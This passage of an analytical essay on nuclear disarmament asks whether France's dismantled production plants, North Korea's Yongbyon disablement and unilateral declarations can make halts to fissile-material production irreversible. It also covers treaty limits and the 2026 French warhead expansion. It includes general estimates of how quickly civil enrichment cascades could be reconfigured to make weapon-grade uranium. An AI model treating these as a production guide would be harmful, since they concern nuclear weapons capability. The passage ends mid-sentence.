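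### The French plants

| Plant | Essential equipment gone | What remains | Beyond restarting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierrelatte | Diffusers, barriers, compressors, pipes | Mostly buildings | Yes |
| UP1 | Part of the process equipment | Vitrification workshop, old waste, perhaps the dissolvers | Yes, in practice |
| G1, G2 and G3 | Cooling equipment outside the core | Graphite cores | Probably, but only because rebuilding would be hard |
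| Célestins | Probably the fuel | Unclear | Too little is public to say |

Pierrelatte is clearly beyond restarting. Its barriers have been crushed and set in concrete, so even if the owner had secretly kept every compressor, there would be nothing to pump gas through. Resuming enrichment there would require building a new plant inside the old buildings.

UP1 is a less clear-cut case. The CEA scheduled the dissolvers and the most radioactive tanks for last, so some essential equipment may still be standing. But reprocessing takes a series of steps, and the plant cannot separate plutonium if the equipment for some of them is missing. To restore it, the CEA would have to install new machinery in contaminated rooms after nearly thirty years of dismantling, and it would almost certainly prefer to build a new plant. The vitrification workshop is still needed, but it cannot extract plutonium.

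The graphite cores of the three old reactors are still in place, so the reactors are beyond restarting only if France could not, or would not, rebuild the cooling circuits and controls around them. That judgement is weaker than the one on Pierrelatte because it depends on an estimate of how hard the rebuilding would be, and such estimates have twice been wrong in North Korea.

### The cooling tower at Yongbyon

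North Korea made its plutonium in a small reactor at Yongbyon, rated at five megawatts of electricity. Like G2, it has a graphite core cooled by carbon dioxide gas. The gas heats water in a second circuit, which originally ran to a cooling tower.

In 2007 North Korea agreed with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States to shut down and disable its Yongbyon nuclear complex. The parties understood disablement to mean making a restart "more difficult, but not impossible". Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, inspected the work in February 2008. Workers had cut sections of the water pipe outside the reactor building and stripped about 240 cubic metres of wood from inside the cooling tower. At the reprocessing plant they had removed drive mechanisms and cut two of the four steam lines. North Korea stored the equipment it removed.

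Hecker and others estimated how long it would take to undo individual steps.

| What North Korea would have to restore | How | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Water pipes of the second circuit | Replace the cut sections | "Days to a week" (Hecker, in 2010) |
| Cooling tower | Rebuild the wooden interior | A year (the plant's chief engineer); much less (Hecker) |
| Fuel for the reactor | Machine and clad rods already in storage | Close to a year (Hecker) |
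| Front end of the reprocessing plant | Put the stored parts back | "A month or so" (Hecker) |

Crews can work on all of these jobs at once, so the restart date depends on the slowest, which was preparing the fuel. North Korea had less than a quarter of a load ready to use, and finishing the rods in storage meant re-equipping part of the fuel plant. American officials wanted to bend those rods, which Hecker thought would delay a restart by several more months. He also suggested selling them, which would add about a year. North Korea refused to do either until it received more in return.

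North Korea agreed instead to blow up the cooling tower, and did so on 27 June 2008. The Bush administration wanted a "striking visual" of the disablement, according to 38 North's *Satellite Images Show New Construction at North Korea’s Plutonium Production Reactor* (2013). The tower was already unusable because its interior had been removed before the demolition.

Some of the coverage exaggerated the significance of the cooling tower's demolition. PBS News Hour's *N. Korea Destroys Plutonium-producing Reactor* (2008), a news summary published that day, claimed in its headline that the reactor had been destroyed, although it was intact. World Nuclear News' *Yongbyon cooling tower demolished* correctly noted that the tower was not a nuclear component. It then stated that the reactor could not restart without a new tower, and that satellites would easily spot its construction.

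The deal broke down within weeks. The United States refused to take North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism until North Korea accepted a verification plan, and North Korea stopped disabling the complex in mid-August. By the American count, it had completed eight of eleven steps. Crail reported in *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant* that the three unfinished steps were removing the irradiated fuel, removing the control rod drive mechanisms, and making the fresh fuel unusable. All three concerned the core or its fuel, so North Korea had not yet completed the steps that would be hardest to reverse.

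North Korea turned first to the reprocessing plant, which Hecker called the least disabled of the three facilities. It had disabled only the end where fuel entered, partly because the rest held about 80 cubic metres of highly radioactive waste. It had left the shielded rooms and plutonium laboratories untouched. The CEA, by contrast, set out to remove the equipment that separates plutonium at UP1.

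North Korea hedged for a while. It resumed unloading the reactor at 15 rods a day and had removed about 6,000 of the 8,000, according to Hecker's slides, published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022). The reactor then stood idle for several years.

### How the reactor came back

Work on the cooling system began in February or March 2013, and North Korea announced in early April that it would restart the reactor. 38 North, a website that analyses satellite images of the country, immediately suspected that North Korea would not build a new cooling tower. There was now a pump house on the nearby Kuryong River, built for a newer reactor next door. There was also a precedent in Syria, where a copy of the Yongbyon reactor, bombed by Israel in 2007, used a pump house instead of a tower.

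38 North's *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor* (2013) reported steam rising from the generator building on 31 August. Its *More Evidence That North Korea Has Restarted Its 5 MWe Reactor* (2013) described an image from 19 September that showed hot water pouring into the river from a new buried pipe. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation also says the reactor draws its cooling water from the Kuryong River and returns it there. The reactor was running again a little over five years after the demolition of its cooling tower, but only about five months after images first showed the new construction, so most of the gap reflects North Korea's decision to wait.

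A reactor of this type must be cooled, but it doesn't depend on any particular cooling tower. It produces a little under a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so to make six kilograms a year, the usual estimate for Yongbyon, it must get rid of more than 6,000 megawatt-days of heat. The operators can send that heat into the air or into a river.

Without its cooling tower, the reactor needed more river water. Floods in July 2013 had buried the intake cisterns in sand, so the operators apparently ran temporary pipes to a pool 25 metres away, according to 38 North's *Nuclear Safety Problems at North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (2014). Floods and ice have kept damaging the dam and other waterworks the reactor relies on, though Open Nuclear Network (2026) cautions that this does not prove it ever lost cooling. The reactor has run on and off for thirteen years without the tower,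 and in mid-2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said it still appeared to be running (Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*).

Other parts of the reactor were better targets than the tower. Before the work began, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) published a list of options that included the tower, the blowers that push gas through the core, the equipment that transfers heat to the water, the control rods and the fuel-loading machine. Another option was to scatter cadmium or gadolinium powder through the fuel and control-rod channels. Both metals absorb neutrons so strongly that a chain reaction could not start until someone had cleaned the powder out. Destroying the blowers would probably have delayed a restart longer than destroying the tower, though it would have been much less dramatic on television.

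### Is G2 really beyond restarting?

France has dismantled much more of G2 than North Korea had of the Yongbyon reactor. France removed the circuit that carried gas through the core, while North Korea had cut only the water pipes outside the building. A river pump house can't replace a gas circuit, so Yongbyon gives no reason to expect G2 to restart. It does raise the question of which missing parts would be hard for France to replace.

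France builds its own power and submarine reactors, so it could make new blowers, pipes and heat exchangers. The more unusual part of a graphite reactor is its core, a precisely machined stack of very pure graphite. France still has this part, but after years of irradiation and decades of waiting it could well be too distorted for safe use. Fuel would also be a problem, because France shut its last power station of this type in 1994 and has had no reason to make such fuel since.

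The second North Korean example is a larger reactor at Yongbyon, designed to produce 50 megawatts of electricity and left unfinished in the 1990s. Hecker judged in 2008 that it was not salvageable and that North Korea would have to start over. In the spring of 2022, satellite images showed workers laying and burying a pipe between the reactor's cooling system and a pump house. Arms Control Wonk's *50 MWe Reactor* (2022) called this the first unambiguous sign that North Korea was moving to complete the reactor.

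Hecker was forecasting production over only five to ten years, and fourteen had passed. Connecting a pipe also isn't the same as finishing a reactor. But he had visited the site repeatedly and was about as well qualified as any outsider could be, and a reactor he had written off still turned out to be worth working on. Open Nuclear Network similarly argues that the operating history of the people at Yongbyon does not support the assumption that they are incompetent.

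I would call G2 "very unlikely ever to run again", which is weaker than the CEA's "irreversible". France would probably find a new reactor quicker, safer and easier to license than restarting G2, but that is a judgement about what France would prefer, and a suspicious government might not share it. Removing the graphite would settle the question. France could settle it sooner by putting neutron absorbers into the channels, though they would complicate the eventual disposal of the graphite.

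The same caution applies to G1. The reactor was air-cooled, so the chimney that the CEA blew up had done much the same job as a cooling tower. The demolition was less important than the CEA's earlier removal of equipment from around the core.

### What the physical test leaves out

O'Sullivan's test and the IAEA's both apply to one plant at a time. In a country without nuclear weapons, however, the IAEA also safeguards every other declared plant and all declared nuclear material. France has never placed its military material under comparable inspection, so other governments learn less about the country as a whole if Pierrelatte passes the same test.

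The test also ignores who still wants the product. Nick Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, a York study that also appeared as a journal article in November 2023, treats a weapons complex as a large socio-technical system that includes the plants and the laboratories, budgets, careers and political beliefs that keep them in use. On this view, irreversibility is partly political and institutional, and a state that wants to dismantle its complex has to dismantle those supports as well as the plants. Ritchie notes that research on the concept had been limited, and that most of the work in the 1990s concerned particular arms-control agreements. There was no settled standard for "irreversible" when France used the word to describe its dismantling in 2010.

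By Ritchie's broader measure, France unmade rather little, because it dismantled surplus plants within a weapons complex that it meant to keep. CEA/DAM is still responsible for French warheads, and jobs at Eurodif could keep some of Pierrelatte's staff, and their skills, in enrichment.

Yongbyon also supports Ritchie's argument. In March 2008 Hecker concluded that North Korea's leaders had decided to give up plutonium production permanently if the other governments kept their promises. About five months later North Korea halted the disablement over a dispute about inspections and the US terrorism list. The equipment had hardly changed in between, so the reversal was political rather than technical.

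Some critics think irreversibility is the wrong goal. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* calls its strong form a fiction, because a state that built something from scratch once can do so again. This is true, but O'Sullivan's definition already allows for it. Building a new plant takes years and gives other governments a chance to notice. The essay argues more convincingly that being able to go back has helped states to disarm. After the Cold War the United States dismantled thousands of warheads while keeping a modest reserve of others it had withdrawn. North Korea might not have disabled anything if it had been unable to store the parts, though the stored parts then made the deal easy to abandon.

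A state's civil nuclear industry also affects how easily it could restart production. Any country with naval reactors or a mature nuclear power programme has trained people and suppliers to draw on. Making disarmament as irreversible as possible would therefore mean restricting civil enrichment, reprocessing and perhaps power reactors. But the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and few governments would give up that right to make a neighbour's disarmament more durable.

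## What could France and Britain still produce or build?

France does not need Pierrelatte to make weapon uranium. A much larger plant on the same site enriches fuel for power stations, and eight months of its capacity could replace the country's military stock of highly enriched uranium (HEU). France probably also has enough stored material for about five times its present number of warheads. In March 2026 it decided to enlarge its arsenal, and it intends to use this material to do so. Britain is in a similar position on a smaller scale, except that it can no longer reprocess fuel.

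### Eight months of Georges Besse II

The Georges Besse II centrifuge plant has replaced Eurodif, the diffusion plant that fed Pierrelatte in its last years. The new plant started production in 2011 and reached its full capacity of 7.5 million SWU a year in 2016, according to Orano's *Laying of the foundation stone of the Georges Besse 2 plant extension*. That is roughly 25 times Pierrelatte's estimated capacity.

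The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates France's military stock of weapon-grade HEU at 25 tonnes, give or take 6. At a round figure of 200 SWU for each kilogram of 90% uranium, replacing it would take

$$25{,}000\ \text{kg} \times 200\ \text{SWU/kg} = 5\ \text{million SWU}$$

This is two thirds of Georges Besse II's annual capacity. Given the uncertainty in the stock, the plant would need between six and ten months to do the work. It would also need about 5,500 tonnes of natural uranium. Pierrelatte alone would have needed almost 17 years to do the same work.

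France could start with enriched uranium instead of natural uranium. Georges Besse II enriches to 3 to 5% for its customers, and Orano expected to be able to reach 6% during 2026, according to its *Annual Activity Report 2025*. By the SWU formula, reaching 5% takes about 137 of the 193 SWU that go into a kilogram of 90% uranium. If France started with 5% uranium, it could make the 25 tonnes with 1.4 million SWU, or about ten weeks of the plant's capacity. It would need some 480 tonnes of 5% uranium, a little under half of what the plant could make in a year.

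These figures measure capacity, but the plant's layout would slow France down. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link many of them into a cascade. Orano's cascades are set up to make reactor fuel. To reach 90% enrichment, Orano could re-pipe them into a longer series or run the uranium through the existing cascades several times, feeding the product of each round into the next. The second method needs less construction but wastes some capacity. With either method, Orano would have to guard against an accidental chain reaction. A cylinder that safely holds uranium enriched to 5% could be dangerous if filled with uranium enriched to 90%, so the plant would need smaller containers and a new safety case.

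All this might take many months, but France has everything it would need. In one respect, a centrifuge plant is easier to convert than a diffusion plant. Its machines hold very little gas, so a cascade can settle at a new enrichment level within hours or days, while a big diffusion plant takes weeks or months.

France could make weapon-grade uranium without giving up reactor fuel production. Georges Besse II has 14 modules, each averaging about 536,000 SWU a year. One module could make about 2.8 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for over 160 warheads by the Panel's estimate of how much a French warhead contains, while the other 13 kept supplying power stations.

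Orano is also adding four modules of the same design to the plant, which will raise its capacity by 2.5 million SWU, according to World Nuclear News' *Orano to expand capacity of French enrichment plant*. The new modules should start up from 2028 and all be in service by 2030, and they are meant to reduce Europe's dependence on Russian enriched uranium (European Investment Bank's *Progress on Orano’s uranium enrichment plant expansion project* (2025)). ASNR, the safety authority created by the 2025 merger, was still examining the extension when it reported on that year. Once the work is finished, the plant could do the 5 million SWU in six months instead of eight. Other governments would find it hard to object to the expansion because it has nothing to do with weapons.

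### The plutonium route is open in France and closed in Britain

France declared to the IAEA that it owned 96.25 tonnes of separated civil plutonium at the end of 2023. This is about 16 times its estimated stock of weapon plutonium, and the civil plutonium could also be used in weapons if necessary.

If France wanted new weapon-grade plutonium, it would have to take fuel out of a reactor early. EDF's present reactors must shut down to change fuel, so France would lose a lot of electricity. It would not need a new reactor, though, and there is a precedent for using power stations. France's old gas-graphite stations produced plutonium for the military as well as electricity, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The two reprocessing plants at La Hague could then separate the new plutonium. They are built for fuel from EDF's reactors, so the main changes would be to keep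 the military fuel apart and agree on arrangements with the inspectors.

In early 2024 the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, announced that France would extend La Hague's life beyond 2040 and study a replacement for 2045 to 2050, according to World Nuclear News' *France sets out long-term nuclear recycling plans*. Dismantling UP1 removed a plant that France had used for weapons, but the country can still reprocess fuel at La Hague. However, foreign customers give France a reason to keep La Hague civil. The plant holds about 14 tonnes of Japanese plutonium, and Japan would not want its material stored at a weapons plant.

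Britain ended reprocessing in 2022, when Sellafield ran short of fuel to treat. It would have to revive an old plant or build a new one before it could separate any more plutonium. Although its reasons were commercial and it made no show of dismantling, Britain has lost more of its ability to produce plutonium than France, which invited forty governments to watch its plants being dismantled.

### What the centrifuge treaties forbid

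Britain still enriches uranium at Capenhurst, in a plant owned by Urenco, a joint British, Dutch and German company. Each million SWU of capacity at such a plant would be enough to produce about 5 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium a year.

Urenco was created under the Treaty of Almelo, which the three governments signed in March 1970 (the UK government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971) has the text). France joined the arrangement later, on terms the four governments agreed at Cardiff in July 2005. Areva, Orano's predecessor, wanted Urenco's centrifuges to replace Eurodif. The French Senate described the agreement as the framework for an industrial alliance that would let Areva acquire the technology. The alliance is a joint venture, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which develops and makes the centrifuges.

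Both treaties ban the production of uranium for nuclear weapons. Under the Cardiff text, in the UK government's *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2007), operators in France "shall not produce weapons grade uranium for the manufacture of nuclear weapons".

| | Almelo (1970) | Cardiff (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may not make weapon uranium | The joint enterprises, now Urenco | Anyone in France who builds or runs a plant with ETC's centrifuge technology |
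| Safeguards | Euratom or British accounting, plus any IAEA agreement in force | French plants "shall be placed and remain" under IAEA safeguards |
| Earliest withdrawal by one government | July 1982, on a year's notice | July 2036, on a year's notice |
| After withdrawal | The ban and the safeguards continue until the governments make other provision for them | The same |

The Cardiff agreement's withdrawal clause is unusually strong. If France left the agreement in 2036, Georges Besse II would still be subject to the ban and to inspection. Nuclear-weapon states normally choose which of their civil plants to offer to the IAEA, but under the safeguards article France has given up that choice for plants that use the shared centrifuges.

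However, both bans cover only weapon-grade uranium for weapons, so they don't apply to HEU for submarine reactors, and neither treaty defines weapon-grade. Read literally, they might also allow one plant to enrich uranium to 5 or 15% for another plant to enrich to weapon-grade, as Eurodif did for Pierrelatte after 1982. Germany and the Netherlands would surely call this a breach, and the purpose of the treaties would support them.

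Both treaties also restrict a particular industry rather than the whole state. The Cardiff agreement bars France from supporting commercial centrifuge research outside ETC without first offering the work to ETC, but it does not mention military research. France could design its own centrifuge for a weapons plant if it used none of the shared technology. Britain opened a separate defence enrichment plant at Capenhurst in the 1980s, when the Almelo treaty had been in force for more than a decade.

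The Cardiff agreement also lacks a reliable way to enforce the ban. The four governments first try to settle a dispute in a committee that decides unanimously, and then by negotiation. After that, any government involved may ask for arbitration, unless another government "objects on security grounds". France might well raise such an objection in a dispute about its nuclear weapons. Its partners would have more leverage through ETC, which they partly control, because France depends on the company for new centrifuges and probably for much of the technical support.

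Safeguards would be more likely to expose a conversion than to prevent one, and the Euratom treaty exempts material that a state needs for defence. Britain has left Euratom, and its current safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect on 31 December 2020, according to the UK government (2024). That agreement also allows Britain to withdraw material.

So a French or British government that wanted to make weapon uranium in a civil plant would face some months of engineering, followed by a serious legal problem. France would be breaking a treaty with two neighbours that do not have nuclear weapons, at a time when it is asking both to join its nuclear exercises or discuss its deterrent. A president could still choose to break the treaty, but could not bring back Pierrelatte's barriers simply by deciding to.

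### How many warheads could France make from its stock?

France has less reason to consider producing more while it has so much material left. The quantities are classified, as IN2P3's *A separate system* confirms, so every published figure is an outside estimate. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that France produced about 7 tonnes of plutonium and used about one tonne in nuclear tests, which leaves 6 tonnes, give or take one.

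The amount of fissile material in each warhead is also secret. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials to produce* estimates that 300 French warheads contain about 1.2 tonnes of plutonium and 5 tonnes of HEU. That is an average of about 4 kilograms of plutonium and 17 kilograms of HEU per warhead.

| Material | Estimated stock | Per warhead | Warheads the stock allows |
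|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon plutonium | 5 to 7 t | 4 kg | 1,250 to 1,750 |
| Weapon-grade HEU | 19 to 31 t | 17 kg | about 1,100 to 1,900 |

The central estimate is that there is enough of each material for 1,500 warheads, five times the current arsenal of 300. A warhead of this kind needs both materials, so the scarcer one limits how many could be built.

The real number would be somewhat lower, because machining leaves scrap and the CEA has to keep some material in the workshops. The allowance per warhead could also be too small. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and if French warheads needed as much, the low estimate of 5 tonnes would still be enough for more than 800. Under any plausible combination of these figures, France has enough fissile material for an arsenal of 400 or 600 warheads.

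The 1996 halt caps the French arsenal, since France can't build warheads without fissile material, but the cap is somewhere above a thousand warheads. France has never had much more than half that number.

### The order of March 2026

On 2 March 2026, at the Île Longue missile submarine base, President Emmanuel Macron said, "I have decided to increase the numbers of warheads of our arsenal" (Newsday, 2026). He gave no figure. Until then France had declared a ceiling of 300 warheads, which Sarkozy set in 2008 and François Hollande and Macron later repeated. Macron justified the increase mainly by arguing that other countries' defences were improving and that France might face several adversaries acting together.

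France also stopped disclosing the size of its arsenal, so outsiders no longer have a known number of warheads to use in estimating how much of its stock of material is left over. Estimates of the stock itself were already uncertain by a sixth for plutonium and nearly a quarter for HEU.

The minister of the armed forces, Catherine Vautrin, later told the newspaper Le Dauphiné Libéré that the material would come from warheads France dismantled after the Cold War. She said France had kept their plutonium and uranium and had a "fully sufficient" stock for the new warheads.

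Her claim is easy to believe for a moderate increase. The French arsenal peaked at over 540 warheads and had fallen to about 290 by the time Macron spoke, according to *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026), Astrid Chevreuil's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. At the Panel's figures, the roughly 250 retired warheads would have contained about a tonne of plutonium and 4 tonnes of HEU. That material alone would let France nearly double its arsenal. France would still have nearly 4 tonnes of plutonium that was never in the retired warheads or the remaining 290.

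A surplus of about 4 tonnes is a little strange. It may come from the expansion that France planned in the 1980s and then abandoned. The Panel may also have overestimated French production or underestimated the amount of material per warhead. Vautrin's statement does not help decide between these explanations, because she mentioned only material from warheads.

The material still has to go through Valduc, the CEA site in Burgundy that makes the nuclear parts of French warheads. Cartier (2026), in *Les cocottes de Valduc peuvent-elles fournir suffisamment de matières*, asks whether the site holds enough material for the larger arsenal, and the estimates suggest that it does. France made the last of the plutonium in 1992, and about four fifths of one minor isotope, plutonium-241, has since decayed into americium, which emits gamma rays and makes the metal more hazardous to handle. Valduc may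 need to purify old plutonium before reusing it. The HEU has hardly changed. If Valduc slows the programme, the cause is more likely to be the rate at which its workshops can process metal than a shortage of metal.

France has also kept an organisation to supply plutonium, HEU and tritium. CEA/DAM took on this job in 1995, the year before the halt, and its officials described this to the French National Assembly as one of its continuing missions. With the production plants gone, the job is mostly looking after and recycling existing stocks.

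Opinion is divided on whether the larger arsenal fits "strict sufficiency", the doctrine that CEA/DAM cites as the reason for dismantling Pierrelatte and Marcoule. Benoît Pelopidas, a professor at Sciences Po in Paris, told Revue21 that the doctrine had meant refusing to follow other states when they built more weapons. He said Macron was now increasing French numbers because others had increased theirs, which he called the definition of an arms race. Chevreuil replied in effect that sufficiency was never a fixed number, and that France has always sized its arsenal to get through an adversary's defences.

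Chevreuil's reading fits the official language better, but it is less reassuring for anyone relying on the halt. If the standard of sufficiency rises whenever a rival improves its missile defences, so does the amount of fissile material France considers sufficient. In 1996 the government said it could stop production because it had enough material, and in 2026 it still has enough by a wide margin. The expansion is compatible with the 1996 commitment because it uses material produced before the halt, so it is little evidence of what a French government would do if stocks were running low.

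### Tritium is the tighter limit

Vautrin said tritium was the one exception, because it could not be recycled. She said the president had launched a national programme to supply it. The CEA can in fact recover the tritium left in an old warhead and reuse it, but half of it decays every 12.3 years. By the end of 2026 France will have less than two fifths of the tritium it had when the Célestins reactors shut in 2009.

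More warheads make this problem arrive sooner. Suppose that France needs a fixed amount of tritium per warhead and makes no more. If it doubles the arsenal, the stock has to be twice as large at any given date, so it runs short 12.3 years earlier. Even a 25% increase costs about four years:

$$12.3 \times \log_2 1.25 \approx 4.0\ \text{years}$$

A tritium reserve that would have lasted 290 warheads until 2040 would last 580 only until about the end of 2027. (The date of 2040 is invented for the example, since the size of the reserve is secret.)

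In March 2024, two years before Macron's speech, France announced a programme to make tritium at EDF's Civaux nuclear power station in western France, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The usual method is to put lithium in the reactor, where neutrons split it into tritium and helium. Since the programme came before the expansion, France evidently needed new tritium for its existing arsenal, and the expansion makes that need more urgent.

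Like the Célestins, the programme falls outside the halt, but it brings a civil power station back into weapons work fifteen years after France closed its last military production reactors. EDF does not need to build a reactor like the Célestins for this, which suggests how France might proceed if it ever wanted plutonium as well.

### Britain's higher ceiling

Britain raised its limit five years before France. In 2010 it planned to cut its stockpile from a ceiling of 225 warheads to no more than 180 by the mid-2020s. The March 2021 Integrated Review of defence and foreign policy dropped that plan and raised the ceiling to 260. Under the review, Britain also stopped publishing some figures on how many warheads it has in service.

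Chevreuil compared France's new secrecy to this review. The comparison is slightly unfair to Britain. The UK government told other NPT members in 2025 that it would continue to publish its overall limit of 260 warheads, whereas France no longer publishes any limit.

The new ceiling requires no new plutonium. If a British warhead contains 4 kilograms, as the Panel's figures suggest for French ones, 260 warheads would contain a little over one tonne, about a third of the stock that Britain kept for defence in 1998. The 35 extra warheads would contain about 140 kilograms. Both the British and French increases are compatible with the production halt, and large existing stocks made them easier.

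HEU could become a problem for Britain before plutonium does, because its submarine reactors consume HEU as fuel. Unlike France, Britain has to supply both warheads and submarines from one stock. It will eventually have to buy more HEU, probably from the United States, make its own, or design a reactor that doesn't need it.

Making HEU for submarines would not violate the 1995 halt, and Britain has reserved the right to make it outside safeguards. But if Britain did so, no outsider could tell whether the HEU was going into reactors or into a reserve for warheads.

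The British government would also need its partners' agreement to use Urenco's technology. The Treaty of Almelo forbids each government to use information it receives under the treaty outside the collaboration, "except as may otherwise be agreed". Germany and the Netherlands could therefore refuse to let Britain use the joint centrifuges in a defence plant to make submarine fuel, although the ban on weapon uranium would not apply to that fuel. Britain would otherwise have to use technology that it developed alone or obtained from the United States.

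Britain's tritium supply raises the same question as France's, but Britain has gone longer without production. Chapelcross shut in 2004, and because tritium decays, less than a third of what Britain had then would remain today. Either the reserve was very large or Britain got tritium elsewhere, most likely from the United States, which supplied some under the barter arrangement of the 1960s and 1970s. Resuming production in Britain would be as compatible with the 1995 halt as the French programme at Civaux is with the 1996 halt.

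## Can dismantling do the work of a treaty?

Apart from the centrifuge treaties, which cover one industry, no treaty forbids France or Britain to make weapon material again. A cut-off treaty would. Its supporters expect it to bind every state that makes the material, including India, Pakistan and North Korea, to make restraint a legal duty, and to outlast the government that signs it. They also expect it to give inspectors a right to check compliance. Inspectors would need access to civil plants, which a government could switch to weapon work, and some means of finding secret ones. In 2000 the members of the NPT called for such a treaty within five years. Negotiations had still not started a decade later, when France recalled that call in a working paper.

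| What a treaty should do | British declaration of 1995 | French dismantling from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Bind every producer | No. Hurd spoke only for Britain. | No. France removed its own plants, and other producers kept theirs. |
| Create a legal duty | Probably not. Hurd reported that production had stopped and promised nothing about the future. | No. Demolishing a plant is not a promise, so any duty would have to come from Chirac's announcement. |
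| Provide inspection | No. British enrichment and reprocessing came under safeguards in 1998, through a separate decision. | No. Visitors came by invitation and reported no measurements. |
| Cover civil and secret plants | No. The decision of 1998 covers civil plants, but inspectors have no mandate to search for secret military ones. | No. La Hague and the civil enrichment plant beside Pierrelatte kept working. |
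| Survive a change of government | So far, because each new government has chosen to keep it. | Yes, as far as the old plants go. A new government would have to build replacements. |

A government can bind itself legally without signing anything, so the entries on legal duty need more explanation. The leading case is about French nuclear weapons.

### When a public statement binds a state

In the early 1970s France was testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each asked the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, to stop the tests. France replied within a week that the Court was "manifestly not competent" and asked it to drop the Australian case, according to the Court's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974). France sent nobody to the hearings. The Court ordered interim measures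 in June, and in July France began another series of tests.

Over several months in 1974, France's president, foreign minister and defence minister indicated that the tests of that summer would be the last in the atmosphere. They did so in a communiqué, a diplomatic note, a letter, a press conference and a speech to the UN General Assembly. In December the International Court of Justice held that these statements, taken together, legally bound France. Australia and New Zealand wanted the tests to end, and France now had a duty to end them, so the judges found no dispute left to decide.

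They therefore never ruled on whether the tests had been illegal. *Word Made Law*, a commentary published the following year, points out that the nuclear powers might well have ignored an unfavourable decision. Holding France to its own statements cleverly avoided this problem, though it gave the applicants less than they asked for.

According to the International Court of Justice, a government can bind itself by a spoken or written statement, and nobody has to accept it, answer it or offer anything in return. But the government must make the statement publicly and intend to be bound by it. When a statement limits a state's freedom of action, the Court added, "a restrictive interpretation is called for". The obligation rests on good faith, so other governments may rely on the statement and insist that the state honour it.

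The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, turned this reasoning into ten guiding principles in *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006). The principles have no binding force of their own, and the Commission reached them only after nine reports by its rapporteur. One of those reports records that some of the resistance came from the view that states should be able to make statements without worrying that they had accepted a legal commitment.

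Under the principles, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can bind the country by virtue of the office, but the declaration must be "clear and specific". It creates no duty for other states unless they clearly accept one. Once it has created a duty, the government can't revoke it arbitrarily. To judge whether a withdrawal is arbitrary, the Commission would look at any terms the declaration set for ending it, how far others had relied on it, and whether circumstances had fundamentally changed.

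### Did Britain and France bind themselves?

Both men had the authority. Hurd was foreign secretary and Chirac was president, and both spoke in public.

Hurd said that Britain "has ceased" production, whereas France in 1974 had announced what it was going to do. Hurd's statement describes the past and would remain true if Britain resumed production the following year, so a court reading it restrictively would have trouble finding any undertaking about the future.

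The best argument on the other side is that Hurd announced the halt while asking for a permanent NPT, which he got. Under the Commission's principles, the circumstances of a statement and other states' reliance on it both count, so a lawyer could argue that the non-aligned countries gave up their leverage over the nuclear powers partly because they believed him. This would be hard to prove, since they had several other inducements.

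A close parallel is the set of statements that the five nuclear-weapon states made to the Conference on Disarmament in the same month, April 1995, about when they would refrain from using nuclear weapons against states that had none. Many of those states doubted that the assurances were legally binding, and the International Law Commission remarks in a footnote that the content of the statements vindicates this scepticism. Britain and France were two of the five, and they had the same audience in mind for the halt.

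Both governments later called their halts a "moratorium", which further weakens the legal case because a government that declares a moratorium normally decides for itself when to end it. The word would weaken the case less if the government had fixed a period or named an event that would end the moratorium. France has done neither. Britain has named an event, the agreement of a cut-off treaty, but only to reserve its right to resume unsafeguarded production until then, which is nearly the opposite of promising not to resume.

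France has a slightly better claim to have bound itself. Its officials have repeated the commitment for decades, and the Commission notes that a series of statements can bind a state even if none of them would do so alone. In 1974 the Court also refused to read into the French statements "an arbitrary power of reconsideration", and one could make the same argument about the 1996 announcement. But repetition helps only if the statements together amount to an undertaking, and repeating an open-ended moratorium does not make it any less open-ended.

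On balance, neither halt looks legally binding, and the British one is the weaker candidate. The International Court of Justice has also been cautious since 1974 about treating official statements as binding. In two 1986 cases, one about Nicaragua and the other about the border between Burkina Faso and Mali, it found no sign in such statements that those who made them had meant to accept a legal duty.

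Even a binding promise covers only its stated terms. After 1974 France moved its Pacific tests underground. When Chirac announced a new series in 1995, New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its case. The Court refused that September because its 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests. Five months later Chirac announced the end of fissile material production, and his advisers almost certainly knew how narrowly the Court would interpret his statement.

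A government that believed France or Britain had broken its word would also struggle to find a court to hear its case. France ended its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction in January 1974, while the Australian case was still running. Britain accepts the court's jurisdiction, but since 2017 it has excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear-weapon states take part.

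Legally, a binding declaration could be harder to leave than a treaty. The NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and governments would almost certainly want a similar clause in a cut-off treaty. Unless a state had written such an exit into its declaration, it would have to argue that circumstances had changed enough to release it. This advantage is theoretical while nobody can bring a case against the state, but it means that the two halts are weak because of their wording, not because they are unilateral.

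### What dismantling has in its favour

A treaty needs the consent of the states it is meant to restrain, and the Conference on Disarmament has failed for more than thirty years to produce one on fissile material production. France needed no other state's agreement to dismantle its enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, and the plant's diffusion barriers might still be in place if France had waited for a treaty.

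Dismantling is also better evidence of a government's intentions than an announcement. A government that secretly plans to resume production can announce a halt at no cost, but if it crushes its barriers, it will have to pay to replace them.

It is worth asking how big the loss was. Orano expects to spend about €1.7 billion on the extension of its enrichment plant, which will add 2.5 million SWU a year. That is about €680 for each SWU of annual capacity. Pierrelatte's capacity was around 300,000 SWU a year, so a centrifuge plant of the same size would cost very roughly

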